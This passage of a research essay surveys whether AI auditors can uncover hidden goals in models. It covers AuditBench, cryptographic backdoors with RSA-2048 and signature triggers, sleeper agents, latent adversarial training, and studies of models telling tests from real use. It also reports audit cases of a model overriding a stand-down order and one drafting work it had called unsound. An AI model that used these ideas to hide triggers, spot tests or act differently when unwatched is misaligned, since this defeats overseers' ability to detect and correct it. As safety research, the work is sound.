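*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) measures how well an AI investigator can discover behaviours that other people have hidden in a model. Its test models are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as constant flattery, are easy to see, while others depend on a trigger. For example, one version gives only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic but treats everyone else normally, and another hides messages about AI welfare in its output when its task appears to be producing synthetic data.

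The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that displayed it or on invented documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, using either a milder or a stronger method. Using all four combinations for each of the 14 behaviours produced 56 models.

Human auditing teams can't repeat such a game once they know the answer, so the investigator was an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It could write about 25,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) before it had to submit ten guesses. It succeeded if another model judged that one of them described the hidden behaviour. It had 16 attempts at each target with each of 13 sets of tools, some of which are shown below.

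| Tools available to the investigator | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus batches of plain text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus batches of conversations in which the target writes the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus batches of answers that the target must continue from a given opening | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus records of Petri audits | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus an adjustment to the target's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

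The three best tools used Claude Haiku 4.5 a second time, to write 20 or 100 varied prompts at once. When the investigator had the same three techniques but had to write each prompt itself, it succeeded in only 34.5% to 35.0% of attempts, no better than with chat alone. The same model wrote the prompts in both cases, so the improvement came from trying more prompts, not from using a more capable model. This is good evidence that trying many prompts can partly make up for being less able to predict which ones will work.

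It helped much less with the harder targets. Most of the gains were on models that had learned their behaviour from documents. On models that had learned it from conversations and had the stronger training against confession, the average success rate was 22.2%, and no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

A tester can learn what triggers a behaviour from the target itself, as the version that favours Anthropic researchers shows. When the investigator could only chat with the target, it rarely discovered the behaviour because it had no reason to mention Anthropic. When it had the target write the user's side of conversations, the target produced users who introduced themselves as Anthropic researchers. The investigator then tried users from different AI companies and saw that the target treated them differently. It identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts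 on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. Sheshadri and colleagues explain that the target wrote such users because its training had included them. A schemer waiting for a real chance to seize power may never have seen an example that it could reproduce in this way.

Looking inside the target gave mixed results. One version of the model was sceptical of AI regulation, and the investigator identified this in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone. With a tool that breaks the model's internal activity into recognisable topics, it succeeded in 8, because topics such as AI governance kept appearing. With either of two batch tools, it succeeded in 15. On models with the stronger training against confession, the investigator did slightly worse on average with tools that used the target's internals than with chat alone.

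The investigator often saw the evidence but failed to understand it. One model became more and more enthusiastic during a conversation, and the summaries of its Petri audits described this, but the investigator attributed it to a general habit of pleasing users. Sheshadri and colleagues conclude that it is easy to check whether evidence supports a hypothesis, but hard to generate the right hypothesis from a large space of possibilities. In these cases the generator had already produced a revealing situation, and the hard part was thinking of what the target might be doing.

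People chose all 14 behaviours in AuditBench, so it measures how often an AI investigator rediscovers something a person has already thought of, but not whether the investigator would recognise a goal that had never occurred to anyone. *WeirdChat* comes closer to testing this, because its behaviours arose without anyone planting them.

### Testing for a behaviour without its trigger

Kane and colleagues found a way to detect a hidden behaviour without producing the situation that triggers it. They train the target on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour, but update only a random subset of the trainable parameters, usually between 3% and 25%. A model that already has the behaviour should come to show it more easily than one that has to learn it from scratch.

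They measure this with a ratio, R = e(p) / e(1). The score e(p) is how strongly the model shows the behaviour after training that can change a fraction p of those parameters, and e(1) is the score when training can change all of them. An R near 1 means the restricted training worked almost as well as the full training. The choice of p matters, because no model learns anything if p is too small, and every model learns the behaviour if p is too large.

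To test the method, the researchers built five models, each with a bad habit that appeared only when the model's instructions indicated that nobody would review its answers. One stopped warning users about obvious dangers. Ten existing techniques for drawing out hidden behaviour couldn't distinguish these models from clean ones. Restricted training distinguished all five, though none of the training examples contained the trigger.

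It also separated seven AuditBench models from the ordinary model they came from, using examples that were only related to the hidden behaviour. For the model sceptical of AI regulation, the examples dismissed internal safety checks and urged companies to release powerful models quickly. So a tester may need only a rough idea of what to look for. On Qwen3.6, when 5% of the parameters could change, R was 0.64 for pretending to have run code. It was 0.00 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours the earlier search had also failed to find.

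The tester still has to suspect something close to the right behaviour and needs other models or behaviours for comparison. The method also has nothing obvious to detect in Bostrom's AI before the AI thinks of electrodes. Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit, so its practical value is uncertain. But if it works on larger models, in some cases the tester won't need to imagine the situation, and premise 2 was mainly about situations.

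### Does a stronger generator do better?

AuditBench used only Claude Haiku 4.5 as its investigator, so its results compare tools and can't show what a stronger or weaker investigator would have found. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also newer than Llama 3.3 70B and probably more capable, so AuditBench is a poor test of a generator weaker than its target.

*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. It tested more than 600 pairings of attacker and target models and found that attacks succeeded much less often once the target was more capable than the attacker. This supports premise 2 to some extent, but an attacker is trying to make a model break a rule it has learned to keep, and a goal test may not meet that resistance. The CoinRun agent, for example, did nothing to stop the testers from finding out that it ignored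 the coin. The result is more relevant to a schemer, which would have a reason to resist.

*When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) ran safety tests based on eight Norwegian scenarios, using auditors that ranged from a model with 4 billion parameters to GPT-5. Stronger auditors brought out worse behaviour, both in ordinary models and in versions modified not to refuse harmful requests. But the study never used an auditor weaker than its target, because the researchers assumed that a weaker one couldn't probe the target reliably. That assumption is close to premise 2, so the results can't be used to support that premise.

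They also found that an auditor can be too strong. When GPT-5 did the probing, the safer models' scores fell so far that the differences between them almost vanished. A red team would count this as success, but a tester trying to distinguish two goals would learn very little from it. If a generator pushes every target into the same bad behaviour, H1(x) and H2(x) are again the same action.

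## Are there situations that no generator can produce?

A stronger generator can help only if somebody could write the revealing situation down. In 2016, Christiano described a case where nobody can, in which a system misbehaves only when it is shown a hash collision. A *hash function* turns a text of any length into a string of fixed length, and a *collision* is a pair of different texts that give the same string. For SHA-256, a widely used hash function, collisions must exist because there are more possible texts than strings. Anyone can quickly check a collision by running the function on both texts, but the best known way to find one is to hash about 2¹²⁸ texts and look for a match. A machine that hashed a billion billion texts a second would need about ten trillion years to do this.

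Some conditions like this eventually occur. In February 2017, researchers at Google and the Dutch institute CWI published the first collision for SHA-1, an older hash function, as a pair of PDF files that anyone could download. A target that used a SHA-1 collision as its trigger would have passed every test in 2016, then misbehaved a year later for any user who uploaded both files.

### The factors of a published number

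Christiano's better-known example, from *Worst-case guarantees* (2019), is a model that picks a puzzle such as factoring RSA-2048, behaves badly when it sees a solution and behaves well otherwise. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number from a public contest, the RSA Factoring Challenge, and is the product of two large primes that nobody has found. Even an adversary who understands the model perfectly can't make it misbehave without factoring the number. But if developers deploy the model, somebody will probably publish the factors one day, and the model will then behave badly.

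Christiano calls the example silly, but it isolates one of a generator's four jobs, producing the input. The testers already know both hypotheses, "always behaves well" and "behaves well until the factors appear", and they know which inputs would distinguish them, but they cannot produce one.

A schemer would have a reason to choose a trigger that testers can't produce. The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger explains in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) that a deceptive model looks for ways to tell training from deployment. If testers can't factor RSA-2048, an input that contains its factors didn't come from them, so the model can treat it as a sign of deployment. Hubinger generalises this to any condition that is easier to check than to bring about.

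Digital signatures provide a more realistic case. The holder of a private key can sign a message so that anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, but nobody without the private key can forge it. A target might remember a government agency's public key from its training data and take drastic action only on a message that the agency had signed. The testers couldn't forge such a message, but they could ask the agency to sign one.

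### How far off is RSA-2048?

On 19 September 2026, Stephen Weis, a researcher at Anthropic, used Claude to factor RSA-896, a challenge number with 270 decimal digits. *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) announced the result on a page that lists both factors. If a target had used those factors as its trigger, testers would have struggled to set it off in August, but by October anyone could have done so by pasting in the page.

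The factoring of RSA-896 was the second record in 16 days, as Ivezic (2026) notes in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. The first was the factoring of RSA-260, an 862-bit number. AI coding agents helped adapt and tune the software for RSA-260, but the method was the general number field sieve, which mathematicians already knew. That calculation took about 4,900 GPU-days, worth roughly $414,000, according to Root.cz's *Bolo faktorizované RSA-260, k novému rekordu pomohli GPU a AI agenti*.

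The work of factoring a number grows very quickly with its length. The monitoring site *Is RSA broken?* (2026) estimates that factoring RSA-2048, which has 2,048 bits, would be about 3.5 × 10¹⁰ times as hard as the 896-bit record with the same algorithm. Multiplying even the price of the smaller RSA-260 calculation by that factor gives about $1.4 × 10¹⁶, more than a hundred times what the world economy produces in a year.

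Some attacks on RSA encryption require less computation but don't help with the challenge number. Tom's Hardware's *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* describes one that reduces the work for a 2,048-bit key from about 2¹¹² operations to 2⁹⁰. The attacker must first send a huge number of queries to a device that holds the private key, and no such device exists for RSA-2048.

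A large quantum computer or a better algorithm could make it possible to factor RSA-2048. In early December 2026, US security agencies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptographic systems in use but posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). A British official confirmed a new and valid discovery but declined to name the algorithms (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). If somebody did factor RSA-2048, Christiano's argument would still work with a larger number or a different kind of puzzle.

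### Capability and secrets

The target in Christiano's example can't produce the factors of RSA-2048 either. It only has to recognise them, which takes one multiplication. A second copy of the target couldn't produce the input, so building a generator as capable as the target would add danger without solving the problem.

This case therefore doesn't support the four-premise argument. A far more capable generator might succeed by discovering a new algorithm, but a target that expected its testers to have one that capable could choose a harder puzzle.

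The generator's capability matters more when the trigger is a difficult piece of work that somebody could do. Suppose a target misbehaves when it sees a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Testers had no such proof to show it in 2025, but *Anthropic paper leaves RSA encryption intact as global cybersecurity panic intensifies* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) mentions that OpenAI and Anthropic posted AI-assisted proofs for several long-standing problems in 2026, including this one. When the trigger is a signature, testers need the key-holder's cooperation more than they need intelligence.

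The same asymmetry can help testers, because whoever makes a puzzle knows the answer. A laptop can multiply two 309-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but even a much more intelligent system may be unable to recover them from the product. Testers can build a practice target that behaves badly only when given a trigger that they alone can produce, ask an auditor to find or remove the bad behaviour, and then use the trigger to check the result.

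Developers could try this on a real target by replacing RSA-2048 in the training data with a number of their own. If the target waited for the factors of "RSA-2048", the developers would already have them. They would have to change every copy of the number, and the target could discover the trick by looking up the real one.

A weak generator can also make some perfect fakes. If a scenario includes an encrypted archive, the generator can fill the file with random bytes, and a target without the key can't tell it from a real archive. Faking this detail is therefore easier than spotting the fake, contrary to Premise 3. But a scenario also contains emails, dates and people's reactions, and cryptography doesn't help make those convincing.

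### Backdoors that a tester cannot find

In the RSA example, the testers know what the trigger is. A malicious trainer can sometimes hide even the existence of a trigger, as Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). A *backdoor* is a hidden mechanism that lets someone who knows the right secret change a model's behaviour.

The first construction works for any model and assumes only that secure digital signatures exist. The trainer adds a component that reads part of each input as a message and another part as a signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives whatever answer the trainer wants. Otherwise it gives the original model's answer. In an image, for example, tiny changes to pixel colours could encode the signature.

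Suppose a tester can send inputs to both the original model and the altered one but can't look inside either. Any input on which they differ must contain a valid signature. A tester who found one without having seen the trainer's examples would have forged a signature. By assumption, no efficient procedure can do that. The proof covers every efficient search, including one by an AI system, as long as that system can't break the signature scheme.

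A tester with full access to the altered model might notice the signature-checking component. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore give a second construction, for a simple type of classifier that uses *random Fourier features*. The classifier's first layer compares each input with randomly chosen vectors, and training adjusts only how the model combines the results. The malicious trainer follows the standard procedure, except that the "random" vectors are chosen to have a hidden regularity along a secret direction. Adding a small vector in that direction to almost any input reverses the classifier's answer.

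The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can distinguish these vectors from truly random ones. This is a standard type of assumption in cryptography, related to the difficulty of certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. If it holds, a tester with every number in the model and all the training data could do hardly better than guess whether there is a backdoor. The tester also could not tell a classifier that resists small changes to its inputs from one that the trainer can fool on almost any input.

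The second result lets the tester see more than the first does, but it applies to a much narrower class of models. It doesn't prove that someone could hide an undetectable backdoor in a large language model trained in the usual way. Both results cover only testers who study the finished model. A tester who controls the training can block the second construction by supplying the random numbers. Goldwasser and colleagues also show that, under certain conditions, a user can neutralise a backdoor without finding it, by adding random noise to each input and averaging the model's answers.

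AI developers usually train their own models, so planting a backdoor would require a dishonest employee, a compromised tool or an AI system helping to train its successor. There is no obvious reason ordinary training would produce a signature checker, because nothing in the training data rewards a model for having one. A capable schemer could reason about its situation and decide to wait for the factors of RSA-2048, without any special component. But it would then have to pass up every other opportunity until the factors appeared, perhaps for decades. With an easier trigger, such as convincing evidence of a date after its training ended, it would miss far fewer.

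### Describing the situation instead

Christiano responds to the RSA problem by making the adversary's task easier. The adversary can produce a *pseudo-input*, which describes a situation, such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048", without supplying the input itself. An overseer then judges whether the target would behave badly in that situation, and training penalises the target if so. Hubinger calls this *relaxed adversarial training*.

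Christiano sets two conditions for a workable kind of pseudo-input. It must be reasonably easy for a good model never to behave unacceptably on pseudo-inputs of that kind, and easy for the adversary to find a revealing one if any exist. The first condition excludes descriptions such as "an input that would make the target want to kill everyone", because every target would fail on them, however well it behaves in practice.

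Instead of drawing up a list of forbidden descriptions, Hubinger weights each one by how likely it is to come true. Let α be the described condition. The adversary looks for an α that makes this product large:

P(α arises in deployment) × P(the target behaves unacceptably, given α)

An overseer can estimate and reduce the risk from the RSA target without anyone factoring the number. Suppose there is a 10% chance that somebody will show the target the factors while it is in use, and a 99% chance that it would then misbehave. The overseer would estimate the risk from this condition at 0.10 × 0.99 = 0.099, or almost 10%. If further training reduced the 99% to 0.1%, the risk would fall to 0.0001, or one in ten thousand.

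The same calculation works for other conditions. The probabilities below are made up to show how the weighting works.

| Condition α | Chance that it arises | Chance of bad behaviour if it does | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The input contains the factors of RSA-2048 | 10% | 99% | 9.9% |
| The date is later than 1 January 2030 | 95% | 2% | 1.9% |
| The input is a text whose SHA-512 hash is all zeros | Practically 0 | 99% | Practically 0 |
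| Somebody asks for a recipe | 100% | 0.001% | 0.001% |

If α is "any input at all", the first probability is 1 and the second is the total risk that the testers wanted to know. A more specific description is useful only if it makes the second probability easier to judge. The description "the input contains the factors" makes it easier to judge for a tester who has found the check inside the target and can see what happens after it.

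The third row bears on the common objection that a described condition may be impossible. SHA-512 is a hash function with 512-bit outputs. There are far more texts than outputs, so mathematicians expect some text to produce all zeros, but nobody has proved that one exists. If an adversary had to prove that its condition could occur, it could not do so here. Under Hubinger's formula, it only has to give the condition a probability. Finding such a text would take around 2⁵¹² attempts, so the condition gets almost no weight.

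A target that would misbehave only in an impossible situation is harmless in practice, though it may still be worrying that it would misbehave there. But the likelihood of some conditions is hard to judge, and underestimating it makes a dangerous trigger look negligible. In 2024, for example, an overseer might have thought it very unlikely that anybody would publish the factors of RSA-896 within two years, and would have been wrong.

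The second number is even harder to estimate, because the overseer can't run the target on examples it doesn't have. Hubinger proposes building the overseer from an amplified version of the target, partly because it should then have all the target's knowledge. A condition the target has no information about and can't test for shouldn't affect its behaviour, so the overseer can concentrate on conditions the target could recognise. But the overseer still needs tools for reading the target's internal workings that the target can't fool. Hubinger also notes that estimating the first number carries a risk. The overseer needs a good picture of how deployment differs from training, and if the target learned the same thing, it could choose better moments to misbehave.

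### Changing the target's internal state

*Latent adversarial training* puts a version of this idea into practice by changing the target's internal state directly. When a neural network processes an input, each layer produces a list of numbers, called activations, that the next layer uses. An adversary adds a small change δ to these activations, chosen to make bad behaviour as likely as possible. Developers then adjust the model so that it behaves well despite the change. In symbols, they look for the model parameters θ that minimise the worst loss the adversary can cause:

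min over θ of [ max over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(θ, δ) ]

L measures how badly the model behaves, and ε limits the size of the change. In the RSA example, some internal signal must indicate to the rest of the model whether the factors have appeared. The adversary may be able to switch that signal on without having the factors.

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) tested the method on image classification, text classification and text generation. They used it to remove backdoors without examples of the triggers, and to defend models against types of attack left out of training. Compared with adversarial training on altered inputs, it usually improved both resistance to new attacks and performance on ordinary data.

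In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, some of whom also worked on AuditBench, gave the adversary a more specific aim. It had to push a language model towards a particular kind of harmful answer. Adding this step to existing safety training removed backdoors more effectively, again without the developers knowing the trigger. They did need to know roughly what bad behaviour to look for, much as a tester does with Kane and colleagues' restricted training.

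*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) shows that adversarial training can fail when it uses only the inputs that a red team can find. The researchers trained a model to print a hostile phrase when its prompt contained a certain marker. A red team without the marker found other prompts that produced the phrase, and the researchers trained the model not to print it on those. The model learned to recognise the marker more precisely, so it stopped printing the phrase on the red team's prompts but still printed it when the marker appeared.

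Changing activations is more useful as a treatment than as a test of goals. With a large enough change, an adversary can make almost any model misbehave, including one with no bad goals. Even a small change might be enough, because a well-behaved model that has learned to predict how a hostile AI would act contains much of what it would need to act that way itself. A tester could compare how large a change different models need before they become openly hostile, on the theory that a schemer needs a smaller one than an honest model. But someone who deliberately built a backdoor could spread the check for its trigger across many parts of the network, so that no small change would imitate the trigger.

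### Estimating what nobody has seen

Another way to avoid producing the input is to estimate how often the target would misbehave without observing it misbehave. Wu and Hilton (2024) studied a small version of this problem in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. Their work came out of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded to study AI safety theory. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* presents such estimates as a possible way to reduce worst-case behaviour, including that of deceptive models.

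Wu and Hilton used language models with one, two or four layers, which are tiny by modern standards. They defined eight sources of random text, such as computer code or Spanish, and asked how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next. They chose tokens that ranked first on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion inputs. They ran each model about four billion times to find the true rates, but allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. Ordinary sampling is nearly useless with so few runs, since an event with a probability of one in a billion has only about one chance in 15,000 of turning up.

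They compared two kinds of method with ordinary sampling. *Importance sampling* searches for inputs that produce the rare output, then corrects for the search. If the search makes an input a thousand times as common as normal, each appearance counts for a thousandth as much. *Activation extrapolation* runs the model on ordinary text, records the numbers from which the model picks its next token, fits a probability distribution to them and calculates how much of that distribution lies in the region where the model would pick the rare token. This method doesn't need to find an input that produces the rare output.

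Importance sampling and activation extrapolation both beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. But importance sampling works only if the search can find examples of the rare behaviour, so it doesn't help with the RSA problem. Activation extrapolation could in principle deal with a trigger that nobody can produce, but it was less accurate even on these tiny models.

The more basic difficulty is deciding which inputs to average over. Suppose the source of text is a random string of 309 digits, about the length of each factor of RSA-2048. The chance that it matches one of the two factors is about 2 in 10³⁰⁹. In deployment the chance may be 10%, because people will be trying to factor the number and will publish the answer if they succeed. An estimate that is exactly right for random text can therefore be wrong about deployment by hundreds of orders of magnitude. Wu and Hilton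 considered such shifts, and argue that developers could leave a margin for them by training a model to make the estimated probability of bad behaviour as low as possible. No realistic margin covers a gap this large, so the estimate would have to use a source of text in which somebody might have factored the number.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) applied a related idea to larger models in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each query, they estimated the probability that the model would respond with a particular bad behaviour, such as helping with dangerous chemistry. They found that the highest probability in a set of queries grows predictably with the size of the set, so they could use a small test to forecast it for a set up to a thousand times as large. This is useful to a company whose model will answer billions of questions, but it depends on the mildly bad queries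 giving some indication of what the worst ones will be like. The RSA target behaves perfectly on every query that doesn't contain the factors, so there is no trend to extrapolate.

### When the description is out of reach too

All these replies become harder to make if the trigger's builder has also hidden what the trigger does. In the simplest version of the RSA target, the testers can see a check for the factors and the harmful instructions that the target follows if the check succeeds. But the builder could encrypt the instructions, with the factors as the key. Switching on the internal signal then wouldn't help the testers, because the target couldn't decrypt the instructions without the factors. The testers could find the encrypted block and refuse to deploy the model, but they couldn't find out what the block was for.

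In *Unelicitable Backdoors in Language Models via Cryptographic Transformer Circuits*, Draguns, Gritsevskiy and colleagues (2024) showed that cryptographic triggers can work inside the type of network that language models use. They built backdoors that a defender can't set off even with full access to the model, but they don't claim that these backdoors are completely undetectable. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) give a theoretical method for hiding the mechanism as well. It relies on *indistinguishability obfuscation*, which scrambles programs so that any two of the same size that always give the same answers become impossible to tell apart. Known ways of doing this are far too slow for a large model.

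A defender who can't find the trigger beforehand might still recognise it when it arrives. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this possibility as a game. An attacker alters a function so that it behaves differently on a randomly chosen trigger but the same on almost all other inputs. The defender receives the function and one input, and must decide whether the input is the trigger. If the function comes from a class that an efficient algorithm can learn from examples, the defender can win efficiently. But if indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, no efficient defender can win for every program of reasonable size. The defender's chances therefore depend on whether the model's behaviour can be learned efficiently and whether anybody has deliberately scrambled it.

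## How capable must a generator be to make a situation convincing?

Most situations that testers care about contain no secret key or unsolved puzzle, so someone could write them, but the target might notice that they were made up. Premise 3 is that faking the details is harder than spotting a fake, and researchers have now measured this for several leading models.

How convincing a staged opportunity must be depends partly on what the target stands to lose. Suppose a scheming AI system would gain G by seizing a real opportunity and lose L by seizing a staged one. If it thinks the opportunity is real with probability p, it does better by acting when pG > (1 − p)L, or p > L/(G + L). If L is nine times G, the system should act only when it is more than 90% sure the opportunity is real.

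Even a perfect fake might not make the target confident enough to act. If the target knows that 99 out of 100 such opportunities are tests, it will give a flawless copy of a real one only a 1% chance of being real, and so do nothing. It would also do nothing if the same opportunity arose in real use, because the two would look identical. A test can therefore be informative even if the target suspects it, provided the target would be just as suspicious of a real opportunity. The test is misleading when the target can tell the two apart.

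### Two measures of suspicion

Petri audits are a good place to study this because the auditor gets only a short seed instruction and invents nearly everything the target sees. The auditor also writes the target's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. If it makes up the contents of a file, they have to agree with everything it has already made up.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, measured the realism of these audits in two ways. One was spoken suspicion, or how clearly the target states in its answers or visible reasoning that it is being tested. Two judge models scored this from 1 to 10, and their average had a correlation of about 0.8 with one researcher's ratings of 65 transcripts. A target can suspect a test without writing it down, so this measure probably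 understates the target's suspicion.

The other measure was the *realism win rate*. A separate copy of the target judges which of two transcripts is more realistic, one from an audit and one from real use. The win rate is the share of pairs in which it picks the audit, so 50% would mean it can't tell them apart. This measure probably overstates what a target notices during an audit, because the copy knows that one transcript is a test and has a real one to compare it with.

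### Using the target as a critic

Ahlqvist and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 audit four targets on 149 scenarios. They switched off Petri's ability to roll a conversation back, so each audit produced a single transcript, and limited the auditor to 30 turns. When the target was Sonnet 4.6 itself, the audits won only 10% of the comparisons. This supports premise 3, since the generator was as capable as the target and its audits still usually lost.

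The researchers then tried a method they call *critique refinement*. At each turn, the auditor drafts four versions of its next message or tool result. A copy of the target reads each draft and suggests how to make it look more like real use. The auditor rewrites the draft, and another copy of the target compares the new version with the old and keeps the more realistic one. After two rounds, a knockout among the four remaining drafts picks a winner, and the target under test sees only that draft. Each turn takes 12 drafts, 8 critiques and 11 comparisons.

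| Target | Win rate, ordinary audit | Win rate with critique | Cost of an ordinary audit | Cost with critique |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | $0.93 | $19.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | $1.44 | $33.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | $1.53 | $28.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | $0.83 | $23.90 |

The costs are averages over a smaller set of 50 scenarios, and those in the last column are estimates of what the method should cost. The researchers spent more, up to about $79 per audit, because they were repeatedly charged full price for text their software could have reused. Even by these estimates, critique made an audit 18 to 29 times as expensive. All four targets also voiced less suspicion, although GPT-5.5 had voiced very little to begin with.

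The auditor was the same model in both conditions. The improvement came from giving it access to the target's judgments of what looks fake, which testers can always get by running another copy of the target, however capable it is. So the generator doesn't need to be able to spot every error itself. But the target then influences its own test, and a scheming copy could approve details that reveal to the target that it is being tested. Ahlqvist and colleagues saw no sign of this.

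Critique helped much more than extra attempts. When Sonnet 4.6 was the target, 16 rounds of critique on a single draft raised the win rate from 9% to 34%, while choosing among up to eight drafts without critique barely changed it. In AuditBench, by contrast, an investigator benefited a great deal from sending many prompts at once. A varied batch of prompts can happen to reveal a hidden behaviour, but new drafts from the same auditor tend to contain the same kinds of mistake, which the auditor can remove once a critique identifies them.

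The researchers also tried spending a similar amount on longer audits, with 235 turns spread over several versions of the conversation. For Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic version won 18% of comparisons, while critique refinement won 28% on the same set. For Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, the most realistic version was no more realistic than an ordinary audit, within the margin of error. But the longer audits brought out more bad behaviour. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore think longer audits are the better use of money as long as targets rarely adjust their behaviour to tests, and critique refinement is better if testers fear that targets do.

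### When realism removes the test

Leaving out the awkward part of a fake situation can make it more convincing, but that part is often what separates two hypotheses about the system's goals. Ahlqvist and colleagues had judges score how well each audit carried out its original instruction. With critique, the score fell from 0.88 to 0.73 out of 1 for GPT-5.5 and fell less for the other three targets.

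GPT-5.5's fall was larger because of the critiques it wrote. On the ten scenarios most prone to this drift, the researchers replaced GPT-5.5 with Opus 4.8 in one role at a time, and the audits returned to their instructions only when Opus 4.8 wrote the critiques. Opus 4.8 mentioned the specific purpose of the test in 49% of its critiques, compared with about 9% for GPT-5.5. Critique still improved the win rate on scenarios where the audit kept to its instructions, so drift doesn't explain the whole gain.

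Making a scenario more realistic can remove the conflict it was meant to test. In one scenario, GPT-5.5 played a monitoring system at a power station. In the ordinary audit, it alerted the regulator after finding that managers had reported false pollution figures, and later overrode an order to stand down. In the more realistic version, the plant had exceeded no legal limit, the manager was available and nobody ordered the model to do anything. GPT-5.5 raised one alert through the proper channel and left the decision to management. Its behaviour looks better in the second audit, but a model that respects its managers and one that would override them might both have acted this way, so the realistic audit was no longer a goal-divergent situation for those two hypotheses.

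In other cases, realism made the test more revealing. The ordinary audits often made the harm explicit, and Sonnet 4.6 refused. The refined audits embedded it in routine work, and Sonnet 4.6 went along with more of it. After a partner in a simulated law firm dismissed its objection, the model drafted legal entries on grounds it had just called unsound in its own memo. Across all scenarios, the scores for worrying behaviour rose for three targets and fell for GPT-5.5.

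### Borrowing real parts

An auditor makes fewer mistakes if it has less to invent. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used this idea in an earlier study, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026). They built a setup on top of Petri that closely imitated the instructions and tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, and used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the auditor.

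To check the setup, they took tasks from AISI's use of Claude Code and had the auditor re-create them. They then showed models a real transcript alongside a re-created one and asked which was the test. Most models did worse than chance. The best, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. Opus 4.5 is probably more capable than the auditor, Sonnet 4.5, so a weaker generator came close to fooling a stronger target. This is the best evidence here against premise 3.

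But these were ordinary tasks. When Souly and colleagues also used the setup to give models opportunities to sabotage AI safety research, they found no confirmed sabotage, and the models could usually tell these tests from real use. The models' explanations often cited the sensitivity of the situation. The researchers therefore distinguish suspicion caused by the environment, such as a badly faked file, from suspicion caused by the task.

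A better generator can fix flaws in the environment, but it can do little to make the task itself less suspicious. A request to retrain a model's successor may look like a test even when every file is perfect. Souly and colleagues point out that this needn't invalidate the result, because a real request of the same kind should arouse the same suspicion. This is hard to check, since companies probably don't yet give models many of these tasks in real use. Once they do, such requests will become ordinary, and a target may have less reason to suspect them than it has in today's tests.

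Ahlqvist and colleagues went further and put the target inside a real *agent harness*, the software that connects a model to its tools and supplies its instructions. Their method, DISH, runs a harness such as Claude Code and intercepts the messages between it and the target. This lets the auditor control what the target reads while keeping the harness's instructions and tool descriptions genuine.

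On 24 coding scenarios, DISH raised the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 from 9% to 21%. The win rate for the other four targets reached 3% at most, and only the gains for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. Combining DISH with four rounds of critique worked best for every target, but GPT-5.5's win rate was still only 9%. DISH alone didn't reduce the targets' stated suspicion.

The researchers also repeated AISI's check with 50 real coding tasks and newer models. Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 spotted the fake more than 80% of the time, whether it was made with DISH or with critique alone. The best model in AISI's study had managed 62%. The two studies used different transcripts and questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that models have improved at spotting fakes faster than testers have improved at making them.

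### Does a stronger auditor do better?

The results for the four targets suggest that more capable models are harder to fool, but not how much this depends on the capability gap between auditor and target. Sonnet 4.6 was always the auditor, so the gap changed only when the target did. Changing the target also changed the replies, the critiques and the standards used to judge the transcripts. GPT-5.5's win rate of 1% might reflect its advantage over the auditor, particular skill at this kind of sorting, or something about how OpenAI trained it.

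Ahlqvist and colleagues addressed one of these problems by swapping the judges for the coding scenarios, so that GPT-5.5 judged the audits of Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.8 judged those of GPT-5.5. DISH and critique each still improved the win rate, so the gains didn't come only from suiting one particular judge. The size of the win rates still depended on which model judged.

In an earlier version of the experiment, the auditor was the stronger Opus 4.7, and each audit used 11 rounds of critique.

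| Target, with Opus 4.7 as auditor | Win rate, ordinary audit | Win rate with critique |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3% | 11% |

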